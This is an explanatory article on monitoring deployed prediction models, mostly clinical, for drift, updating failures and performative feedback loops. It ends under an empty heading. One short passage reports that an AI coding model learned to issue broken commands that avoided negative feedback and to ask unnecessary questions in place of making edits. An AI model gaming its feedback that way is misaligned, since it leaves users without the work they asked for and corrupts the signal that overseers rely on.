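# Monitoring deployed learning systems for drift and feedback in regulated settings

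## Deployed models, data shift and ways of updating

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, are fitted to past examples. A deployed model is one in real use. For example, a bank runs it on loan applications or a hospital runs it on patient records, and people act on its output. Monitoring means checking, after release, that the model still performs as it did when it was approved. Its performance may change even if the software has no fault, because the people whose records it processes can change and some models continue to be updated after release.

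The empirical evidence on data shift and model updating comes mostly from medicine. It may not apply to credit models, because borrowers can take years to default and lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### An early-warning model on a hospital ward

A hospital might use a model to predict clinical deterioration, which *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* defines as a move from the patient's current state of health to a worse one, with a greater risk of adverse events and death. The model calculates a risk score from data in the patient's electronic record (age, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and laboratory results) and recalculates it whenever new readings arrive. When the score reaches a threshold, a nurse gets an alert and checks on the patient.

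One such product on the market, eCARTv5, uses demographics, vital signs, documentation and laboratory values to predict death or transfer to an intensive care unit (ICU) within 24 hours. Its developers developed it using data from 901,491 admissions, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*.

To judge any such score, the hospital needs a label, which records what happened to the patient afterwards. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six early-warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays, and counted a deterioration when a patient died on the ward or went straight from the ward to an ICU within 24 hours of a score. This label arrives quickly, but it depends partly on staff decisions. Staff may transfer a patient because of an alert, so the model can influence its own labels.

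### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. At an eCART score of 94, Edelson and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 52.2% and a specificity of 97.2%. Their rates imply that roughly 110 of every 10,000 scores precede a deterioration. The model flags 57 of those and raises about 277 false alarms among the other 9,890, so about 17% of its alerts are correct. This share is called the positive predictive value. It is low despite the high specificity because deterioration is rare.

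Both measures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) covers all thresholds at once. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that it equals the chance that a random patient who has the event scores above a random patient who does not. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the six-score comparison, eCARTv5 reached 0.895, with results at the seven individual hospitals ranging from 0.866 to 0.931. The comparison's author affiliations include AgileMD, the company that sells eCART.

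AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, although hardly any patient would then reach the threshold. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks match the observed frequencies, which AUROC does not. In an example from the AI glossary of the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer for a group of patients, and about 20 in every 100 of them turn out to have it.

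These figures also depend on the unit of counting, such as patients or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated from each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, and 0.62 when every score was counted. A comparison between years is therefore valid only if both figures use the same unit.

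### What a good test result promises

Before release, the developer runs the model on test data that was not used in training. As in an opinion poll, the error rate on the sample estimates the error rate in the population it was drawn from, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. The result does not guarantee a similar error rate in a different population, or in the same population five years later.

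In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a single external validation "only a snapshot" and give examples. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, but its calibration worsened. Average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over the period, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Models for kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals also kept an AUROC of around 0.75 over nine years while increasingly overestimating risk. Monitoring only the AUROC would have missed the worsening calibration in both cases.

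A test set can also share the training data's quirks. The same article describes a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that scored 0.78 on a random selection of held-back images. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, the score fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from how the hospital handled its patients, and could have been lost with a new scanner.

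A hospital that copies a model's alert threshold from another hospital could catch a very different share of cases than it expects. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites for the second version of its sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in live use at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's figures. But the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another.

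### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) states how often each combination of the two occurs, and it factors in two ways, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses to sort the possible changes:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is how common each set of readings is, and P(Y|X) is the risk of deterioration given those readings. P(Y) is how common deterioration is overall, and P(X|Y) is how common each set of readings is among patients who deteriorate and among those who do not. Distribution shift means any difference between the joint distribution of X and Y in the data used to develop the model and in the data it is now applied to.

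**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a ward for frail elderly patients. High ages and fast breathing become more common, but a patient with any given readings runs the same risk as before. A model that estimated these risks correctly will still do so. But real models are only approximately correct, and are usually least accurate for kinds of patient that were rare in training, so the error may still rise. The workload changes in any case. The share of patients above a treatment threshold can change substantially while every parameter stays the same, as Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review from an expert group at the UK medicines regulator.

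AUROC can also fall if the new patients are more alike, because similar patients are harder to rank. In a check of 104 cardiovascular models cited by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, the median AUROC was 0.76 on the development data and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from more uniform samples.

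**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a winter infection doubles the share of patients who deteriorate without changing the distribution of features among them. Of 10,000 scores, 220 now precede a deterioration instead of 110. The model flags about 115 of these and raises about 274 false alarms, so the share of correct alerts rises from 17% to about 30%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same because the distribution of scores within each outcome group is unchanged. Calibration worsens, however. If the model's average predicted risk for flagged patients is 17%, which used to be correct, it is now far too low.

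**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X). For example, if the wards acquire equipment for breathing support, patients who once went to intensive care may now stay on the ward. The same readings then lead to fewer transfers, so the model, which was fitted to older data, overestimates the risk. If the mix of patients has not changed, checks on the inputs alone cannot detect this.

The definitions vary between authors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses strict definitions, in which one factor changes and the other stays fixed. Rotalinti and colleagues ask only whether P(X), P(Y) or P(Y|X) has changed, so a single event can count as several kinds of shift. In their example, Covid-19 vaccination lowered the prevalence of the disease and also changed the relation between infection and death. The looser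 definitions are closer to what happens in hospitals, but they blur the distinction between kinds of shift. In the label-shift example, the change in P(Y|X) follows arithmetically from the change in P(Y), even though sick patients present in the same way as before.

In one case that their review classifies as covariate drift, a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and an unchanged AI system recalled three times as many women. That label is doubtful under the strict definition, because if the same breast now produces different pixels, a given pattern of pixels may no longer indicate the same risk.

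### Locked, periodic and continuous updating

A locked model always gives the same output for the same input, and its parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Most medical AI systems now in use remain effectively locked, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's regulator does not allow a medical device to learn while in use. Locking makes a model's behaviour reproducible, but the model can become less accurate as conditions change, as EuroSCORE did.

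With periodic updating, the developer retrains or recalibrates the model on newer data, tests the result and releases it as a new version. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes two forms of periodic updating. In "conventional" updating, nobody monitors the model systematically, and problems are fixed only after a user complains or an occasional audit finds them. In "dynamic" updating, monitoring is constant, although the updates still come one at a time.

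Continuous updating changes a model's parameters during use as new data arrive, in a continuing cycle of monitoring and retraining. Test-time adaptation is a narrower technique that adjusts the model using only unlabelled inputs. With either method, the version that passed the approval test in January may no longer exist in March, so the test result may not apply to the model in use. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The later diagnosis is not necessarily better, because adding training data can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

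Copies of a model can also diverge from hospital to hospital, even without continuous learning. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had tuned Epic's second version on their own past patients before switching it on. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using that version in August 2025, and their copies may not all have the same parameters.

### Who sees what

Four parties have a stake in whether the ward model still works. The developer builds and sells it. The hospital, as deployer, runs it. The regulator allows it onto the market, and an outside auditor may examine it for someone else. How much each party can see of the model and its use usually differs a great deal, though contracts and laws can give any of them more access.

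| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Parameters, training data, test results, record of changes | Current inputs and outcomes at each hospital |
| Deployer | Live inputs, scores, alerts, later outcomes | Parameters and training data of a bought model; other hospitals' records |
| Regulator | The developer's submissions, incident reports, audit findings | A running view of inputs, scores or outcomes |
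| Outside auditor | Published documents; often query-only access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs | Parameters, logs and outcomes |

Rotalinti and colleagues describe emerging guidance that makes developers mainly responsible for monitoring medical devices, while regulators mostly check that somebody is doing it. But hospitals hold the data on outcomes. In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single party can do the job alone. They say developers have to document updates and plan the monitoring, hospitals have to capture the data and report incidents, and regulators have to define what counts as acceptable. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Information about performance is also sometimes shared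 informally. For example, Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting as the source for Epic's own accuracy figures.

### Has the data changed, has performance changed, and why?

These questions need different evidence. Dolin and colleagues frame the first two as statistical tests. The first checks whether the data distribution after release differs from the one before. The second checks whether a chosen performance measure M, such as accuracy, has dropped by more than a tolerance τ that the hospital fixed in advance on clinical grounds. Inputs and scores are available immediately, so a hospital can check them for changes every day. Measuring performance requires labels, which are often late, expensive or missing.

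*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model around each health system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. Over the same period the number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned surgery. If only healthier patients had stayed away and the daily count had remained at 953 alerts, the share would have risen to 14%. Instead, the daily count rose to 1,363, so something about the patients had clearly changed. The study did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and very sick patients should set off more alerts even if it had not.

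Authors disagree about whether monitoring should start with the data or with performance. Dolin and colleagues propose testing performance when there is a significant shift in the data. Rotalinti and colleagues check performance first, then examine the population, the measurements and the labelling. Starting with performance keeps the hospital from investigating harmless shifts, and it seems better wherever labels arrive within a day, as they do on the ward. If labels take years to arrive, the hospital may be able to monitor only the data.

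The hardest question is why accuracy has dropped, since all three kinds of shift can lower it. Rotalinti and colleagues regard working out how much each of several simultaneous causes contributed as an open problem. The hospital still has to attempt it, because the remedies differ. After the mammography update, the remedy was a new decision threshold for the new software version. A rise in the base rate calls for recalibration, and a changed relation between readings and outcomes may mean retraining the model.

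## How shifting inputs change a system that keeps learning

Updating can correct the errors that build up in a locked model, but it can also add errors of its own.

### Drift in locked models

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate the chance that a patient will enter hospital or die within 90 days. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied version 2.5, which the VA trained on 2016 records and began using in January 2019. They applied its original weights to everyone in VA primary care in December of each year from 2016 to 2020, about 5.5 million people a year, and checked who had entered hospital or died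 by the following March.

Veterans in the top tenth of scores counted as high-risk. Between the 2016 and 2018 scores, none of the study's measures changed significantly. By 2020, the positive predictive value had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the share of non-cases that the algorithm flagged had risen from 8.5% to 8.8%, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false alarms. Accuracy and AUROC stayed stable, although calibration was poor among the veterans with the highest predicted risks.

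Positive predictive value fell mostly because the share of veterans who entered hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the algorithm still flagged a tenth of all veterans. It caught about 48% of the true cases in both 2016 and 2020. At those rates, about 14% of its flags would be correct in 2020, which matches the measured figure. Nineteen inputs also shifted, many of them measures of how much care people used, such as office visits and telehealth. But retraining the algorithm without the inputs the researchers had linked to drift did not reduce the drift.

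The timing of the drift only partly fits the pandemic, to which Kolla and colleagues link it. In the yearly figures, about two-thirds of the fall happened from 2018 to 2019. Neither of their two short comparisons covers that step, since one runs from 2016 to 2018 and the other from 2019 to 2020. The outcomes for the 2019 scores came from the 90 days up to March 2020, most of which passed before Covid-19 disrupted American hospitals. Some other change, perhaps in how the VA provided or recorded care, may have contributed.

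The drift also affected a measure that VA offices use to track quality, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. This share changed little between 2018 and 2020, from 2.9% to 2.8%. But among the high-risk veterans who received a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four standard kinds of regression model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, share prices and waiting times at outpatient clinics. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date. Performance degraded with the model's age in 91% of the 128 pairs.

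That figure is weak evidence about medical prediction, because the only health data concerned waiting times. It also counts slow declines and sudden failures together. Vela and colleagues blame unstable models more than changing data, because one model could fail on data that another handled well. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simple linear model stayed accurate. But some of the failures may have occurred simply because a random forest, one of the four kinds of model, cannot predict a share price above the highest in its training data. Its error therefore grows if the price keeps rising.

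A large shift in the inputs can also be harmless. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts low blood sugar up to an hour ahead, using data from a trial of 225 adults with type 1 diabetes. After adjustment for sample size, periods of highly variable blood sugar differed most from the training data. Yet the model correctly predicted a larger share of low blood sugar events in those periods than overall, with about the same specificity.

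### One update, step by step

Online learning, the simplest form of continuous updating, works one case at a time. The model makes a prediction, and when the outcome arrives, a loss function measures how wrong the prediction was. The algorithm then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the model uses the new parameters for the next case. The size of the change depends on the learning rate, η.

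Take a model with a single parameter p, its estimate of how often patients deteriorate. Let y be 1 if a patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise. With the loss ½(y − p)², the update is

p_new = p + η(y − p)

Suppose the estimate p is 10% and η is 0.01. A patient who deteriorates raises the estimate to 10.9%, and a patient who does not lowers it to 9.9%. If the true rate is 10%, one rise of 0.9 points offsets nine falls of 0.1 points, so the estimate stays near 10% on average.

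Suppose the true rate jumps to 20%. Rises become twice as common, so the estimate climbs. On average, each case closes a fraction η of the remaining gap between the estimate and the true rate, so after n cases the gap is (1 − η)ⁿ of its original size. The gap halves after n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − η) cases, which is about 69.

The estimate never settles completely, because every outcome is still either 0 or 1. Each update shrinks the old deviation from the true rate r and adds some new noise, so in the long run the variance V satisfies

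V = (1 − η)²V + η²r(1 − r), which gives V = ηr(1 − r)/(2 − η)

With r at 20%, the standard deviation is about 2.8 percentage points. A learning rate ten times lower makes the estimate steadier but much slower:

| Learning rate η | Cases to close half the gap | Cases to close 90% of it | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 229 | 2.8 points |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,301 | 0.9 points |

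How long this takes depends on how quickly labelled cases arrive. At a hospital with 70 labelled cases a day, the system closes half the gap in one day at the higher rate and in ten days at the lower one. At a clinic with seven a week, it needs ten weeks and almost two years, respectively.

Periodic retraining has the same trade-off, with the length of the training window in place of η. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year window, a model fitted to that window is calibrated to its middle, so the model is already out of date on release.

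Real models have many parameters and use the same ones for different kinds of patient. In a logistic regression with log loss, each weight changes by η(y − p) times the value of its input. If a patient with fast breathing deteriorates unexpectedly, the weight on breathing rate goes up, and so does the predicted risk of every other patient who breathes fast, whatever is causing it.

### Lag, noise and bad records

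Late labels add to the lag. The VA algorithm predicts events over 90 days, so an updating version could not use the outcome of a patient scored on 1 January until April, however high its learning rate.

A higher rate also makes the model respond more to chance. If the alert threshold is close to a patient's true risk, a fluctuation of 2.8 points can switch the alert on or off even though nothing about the patient or the ward has changed. Performance figures also fluctuate, which makes it hard to tell when an update is due. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes models that find neck fractures in radiology reports. One of them, trained on 2017 data and then left fixed, had an average F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.615 across 90-day windows from 2018 to 2022, with a standard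 deviation of 0.100. Some of that variation may reflect real changes in the reports, but a single bad quarter would not be a good reason to retrain.

Recording errors do more damage to a model that keeps updating than to a locked one. If a software fault records every outcome as "no deterioration", then at η = 0.01 the running estimate of the deterioration rate falls from 20% to 10% within 69 cases and to 2% within 230, just as it would if the patients had become healthier. A locked model would keep making the same predictions, and only its measured performance would be wrong.

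Feedback can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and produces a new version about every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model learned to issue broken commands, because these avoided a negative score, and to ask unnecessary questions instead of making edits. In medicine, the labels may come from a model, and *Medical machine learning operations* warns that training on them can make later models worse.

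### Forgetting

*Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning* describes catastrophic forgetting as a model adapting too strongly to the latest data and getting worse at tasks it learned earlier. The running estimate shows a mild form of this, because each new case multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by 1 − η. If one patient in 500 has a rare condition, by the time the next such patient arrives, less than 1% of the previous one's influence remains at η = 0.01, and about 61% at η = 0.001. A larger model can keep some separate parameters for the rare condition, but common cases keep changing the parameters that the two groups share.

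*A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* reports a severe case of forgetting, in which language models ignored instructions after further training on clinical notes. The developers suspect that the training material was too uniform, since it consisted only of notes, with no instructions to follow. Forgetting is also one reason large language models do not normally change their weights in response to individual chats, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026.

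A model trained on a short window of data can miss seasonal patterns. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors followed a much stronger yearly cycle, with higher peaks. A longer window only partly solves this problem because it includes more outdated data.

Overall accuracy may not reveal that a model has forgotten rare cases. *ASBR-CL*, a study of fault diagnosis in machinery, warns that a method that maximises overall accuracy may still miss uncommon stages of wear. The problem would be worse on the hospital ward, where about 110 in every 10,000 scores precede a deterioration. A model that had stopped predicting deterioration would still be right 98.9% of the time. *ASBR-CL* uses replay, which stores some old cases and mixes them into later training, and evaluates the results with measures that give rare classes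 the same weight as common ones.

*Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System* describes a telemedicine system for rural Rajasthan, India, whose main classifier has frozen weights. Instead of updating the weights, the developers refresh a store of verified past consultations, which the classifier uses as examples when it makes a prediction. They say this limits forgetting by design. The predictions can still change whenever the store does, so testing the frozen weights alone would not show how the system behaves a year later.

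### Collapse under test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation has no labels, so it needs a substitute for the loss. The usual choice is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to answer i. With two possible answers, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 90/10 prediction has 0.47. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the entropy, on the assumption that more confident predictions are more often correct. But greater confidence in a wrong answer lowers the entropy just as much. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two shortcuts that reduce entropy without making the model more accurate: inflating the raw scores behind the probabilities, and pushing every case towards the same answer.

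Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, measured the second of these on microscope images from five hospitals. They trained a model to recognise tumour tissue in one hospital's images, adapted it to unlabelled images from another, and tested it on images they had held back. The table shows results for a model trained at Hospital 2 and adapted to two other hospitals, each with tumours in about half of its images.

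| Images from | True tumour share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

Adaptation brought the predictions for Hospital 4 close to the truth. At Hospital 5, the adapted model classified every image as normal.

The difference lies in where each model started. The model converts an image into features and classifies it as tumour or normal according to which side of a fixed boundary those features fall on. Differences in staining and scanners shift the features. At Hospital 5, at least 70% of the tumour images must already have been on the normal side, because the model labelled only 15% of all images as tumours. Adaptation then changed the features but not the boundary. It made each prediction more confident, which moved the misplaced tumour images deeper into the normal group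 and drew in others from near the boundary. Each update therefore began with more lopsided predictions than the last.

*CAMA* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument for models that match images with text. Once every image in a batch has the same top-ranked answer, driving the entropy towards zero forces that answer's predicted probability towards 100%.

Averages can hide these failures. Tent, the standard entropy method, raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) from 87.4% to 87.9% across all the hospital pairs. But on a substantial fraction of the pairs, balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

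Collapse can also develop slowly. *RDumb++* (2026) describes how Tent becomes overconfident on long streams of changing data. An earlier method, RDumb, responds by restoring a saved copy of the model at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. The reset may come too early and discard useful adaptation, or come after the model has collapsed.

Resetting only when necessary would be better, but *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains why this is hard. Without labels, a run of identical predictions could mean that the model has collapsed or that the cases really are alike. On a ward where patients rarely deteriorate, a collapsed model's predictions would look much like a working model's predictions in a quiet week. The same paper found that extra resets did little harm in its image tests and could improve performance, which favours resetting early.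 In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) note that collapse often happens silently and can leave accuracy near zero, and they propose statistical alarms that work without new labels.

### Copies that diverge between sites

Hatherley points out that if each hospital updates its own copy of a model, a doctor who works at two of them can enter the same findings at both on the same day and get different diagnoses.

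The two copies of the system can diverge even if their hospitals treat the same kinds of patient. Suppose both hospitals have a true deterioration rate of 20% and both copies update the running estimate at η = 0.01. By chance alone, the difference between their estimates will have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Even copies that receive exactly the same cases may end up different if the cases arrive in a different order.

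Real differences between patients make the copies diverge further. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at two community and five academic hospitals in Toronto. Fine-tuning it on more and more data from the community hospitals consistently made it worse at the academic ones. At the community hospitals, training on community data alone raised the AUROC by 0.05, compared with 0.04 for training on all seven sites, although the difference between those gains is small compared with their spread.

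Updating a model on local data may improve it where it is used and make it less reliable elsewhere. A developer that tests one copy learns little about the others, and a hospital that adopts another hospital's updated copy has to test it again on its own patients.

### When updating helps

Updating works best when change is slow and lasting, and outcomes arrive quickly. EuroSCORE, for example, came to overestimate mortality after heart surgery by 4.8 percentage points. If mortality had fallen steadily and outcomes had arrived promptly, a running estimate with η = 0.001 would usually have stayed within half a percentage point of the true average. It would not have corrected the ranking of individual patients, but that ranking had stayed reliable. According to Jenkins and colleagues, a successor, EuroSCORE II, did not appear until about 13 years after the original, by which time the outdated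 predictions may already have led to wrong decisions.

Subasri and colleagues compared updating strategies in a simulated deployment from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the model when the data had shifted worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it locked during the pandemic. The best settings used an update interval of 120 days and the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in collecting labels. Longer training periods led to forgetting and overfitting. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the reported AUROC difference of 0.44 over the locked model is implausibly large for an absolute gain. The researchers also seem to have chosen the settings using the same 18 months of data on which they reported the result, which would inflate it.

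Test-time adaptation can also help if it corrects the initial bias. Nielen and colleagues divided each image's influence by the share of images with the same predicted class. At Hospital 5, where the model first predicted 15% tumours, each predicted tumour would start with almost six times the weight of a predicted normal image. Average balanced accuracy across the hospital pairs rose from 87.4% to 96.5%, and none of the pairs collapsed. But tumours made up about half the images at the two hospitals in the table, so it is less clear that the method would work where the condition is rare. Nielen and colleagues warn that their estimate of the class shares may get worse when the classes are very uneven in size.

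Models are updated fastest outside medicine. Cursor reports that a retrained version of its code-completion model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For Composer, frequent updates increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Programmers react to a suggestion almost at once, and a bad one usually does them little harm. Few clinical models get such quick feedback or make mistakes with such minor consequences.

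Updating the model may also be the wrong remedy. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. But the VA flags the top tenth of scores, and standard recalibration doesn't change their order, so the VA would still flag the same veterans. The VA could avoid some of the extra false alarms by flagging fewer people when fewer are at risk.

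In some uses the model should stay fixed. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of audits that compare hospitals, which need one standard method of adjusting for how sick the patients are. If each hospital's model kept learning from local deaths and care at one hospital got worse, its expected mortality would rise along with its actual mortality, and the audit could miss the decline.

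## How a model changes the data it learns from

A model can change a hospital's data because staff act on its predictions, and the results of those actions enter the records that the developer uses to retrain it. New scanners and pandemics also change the data, but they do so independently of the model.

### From an alert to a training record

Suppose a hospital patient has a fast pulse and falling blood pressure. The model predicts a high risk of deterioration and alerts a nurse. A doctor starts treatment hours earlier than usual, and the patient recovers. The hospital's record now pairs dangerous readings with the outcome "no deterioration". When the developer retrains the model on many such records, the new version predicts a lower risk for the next patient with those readings.

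*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "label inversion" for an outcome that changes because a model's alert led to treatment. If the patient recovers, the record of that recovery is correct. But unless the hospital also notes that the alert led to the treatment, a developer cannot tell this patient from one who looked ill but was never in danger.

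The loop occurs only when someone can intervene between the prediction and the outcome. An X-ray model that finds an existing fracture cannot prevent it, so Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to label inversion. They add that a diagnostic model can still distort the data for later prognostic models. If hospitals use the diagnostic model to treat the sickest patients first, severe findings will lead to bad outcomes less often than before.

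A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. In one, a high predicted risk of readmission prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the prediction is self-negating. In the other, a high predicted risk of death may persuade doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. Retraining on the resulting records lowers the predicted risk of readmission and raises the predicted risk of death.

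### Outcomes, sampling and adaptation

In all these hospital examples, the prediction feeds back into the data by changing the person's outcome. The same happens in banking when a high predicted risk of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a bank could correct for this by making its predictions depend on the interest rate.

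A feedback loop can also act through sampling, when predictions determine which outcomes are observed. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it lends to any group of applicants with an estimated default rate below 20%, and two groups both have a true rate of 15%. By chance, the early data give an estimate of 22% for the first group and 10% for the second. The bank lends to the second group, sees more defaults than expected and raises its estimate towards 15%. It stops lending to the first group, so it gets no new repayment data and the estimate stays at 22% however often the bank retrains the model.

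Estimates that are too low therefore get corrected, while estimates that are too high can last indefinitely. Small groups are more exposed to this problem because their early estimates vary more by chance. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a group's share of the training data can shrink with each round until it reaches zero. To correct an estimate that is too high, the bank would have to lend to some applicants the model rejects, or get repayment data from elsewhere.

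Hospital records can have the same gap. If doctors order a confirmatory test only for patients the model flags, the records will contain few diagnoses for the other patients, whether or not they had the disease.

Finally, people may adapt to the model. Borrowers can change their payment patterns to get a better credit score. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms before discharge because patients with a high predicted risk of readmission get extra care. They note that researchers usually assume adaptation changes only the inputs, which would make it a covariate shift. An example from Kehrenberg and colleagues casts doubt on that assumption. In it, families buy books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. If the students do not read them, the relationship between books at home and success changes, which is concept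 drift.

### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the mathematical theory of these feedback loops, called performative prediction, to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. An example with one parameter illustrates most of the theory.

Let θ be the predicted risk for a group of patients with identical readings. Without a model, 30% of them deteriorate. The higher the prediction, the more the staff do for these patients, so the observed rate is

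r(θ) = 0.30 − εθ

where ε is the strength of the effect. With ε = 0.5, a predicted risk of 30% lowers the observed rate by 15 percentage points. Each time the developer retrains the model, the new prediction equals the rate observed under the previous version. If ε is so large that the formula gives a negative rate, the rate is zero.

| Version | Prediction with ε = 0.5 | Prediction with ε = 1.2 |
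|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Long run | 0.20 | Alternates between 0.30 and 0 |

With ε = 0.5, version 1 learns the untreated rate of 30%. Staff respond to its predictions, and only 15% of patients deteriorate. Version 2 learns from those outcomes and predicts 15%, so staff do less and the rate rises to 22.5%. The swings halve with each version, and the prediction settles at 20% because that prediction produces a rate of 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

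At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 20% and 20% of the patients deteriorate. But their risk without treatment is still 30%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 25%, only version 1 triggers the alert for these patients.

The example assumes that staff respond to the predicted number, whether or not there is an alert. Suppose instead that they respond only to the alert, and that their response cuts the rate from 30% to 15%. Version 1 predicts 30% and triggers the alert. Version 2 learns from the lower rate, predicts 15% and triggers no alert, so the rate returns to 30% and version 3 predicts 30% again. The predictions keep alternating, and patients miss the extra care under every second version.

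With ε = 1.2, staff overcompensate. Version 1 leads to so much treatment that nobody deteriorates, so version 2 predicts no risk. Staff then do nothing extra, and 30% of patients deteriorate again. A prediction of about 13.6% would match the deterioration rate it leads to, but retraining never reaches it from this starting point. Few treatments for deterioration are likely to be that effective, so the more realistic danger on a ward seems to be that predictions slowly settle at a misleading level.

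### Stable and optimal models

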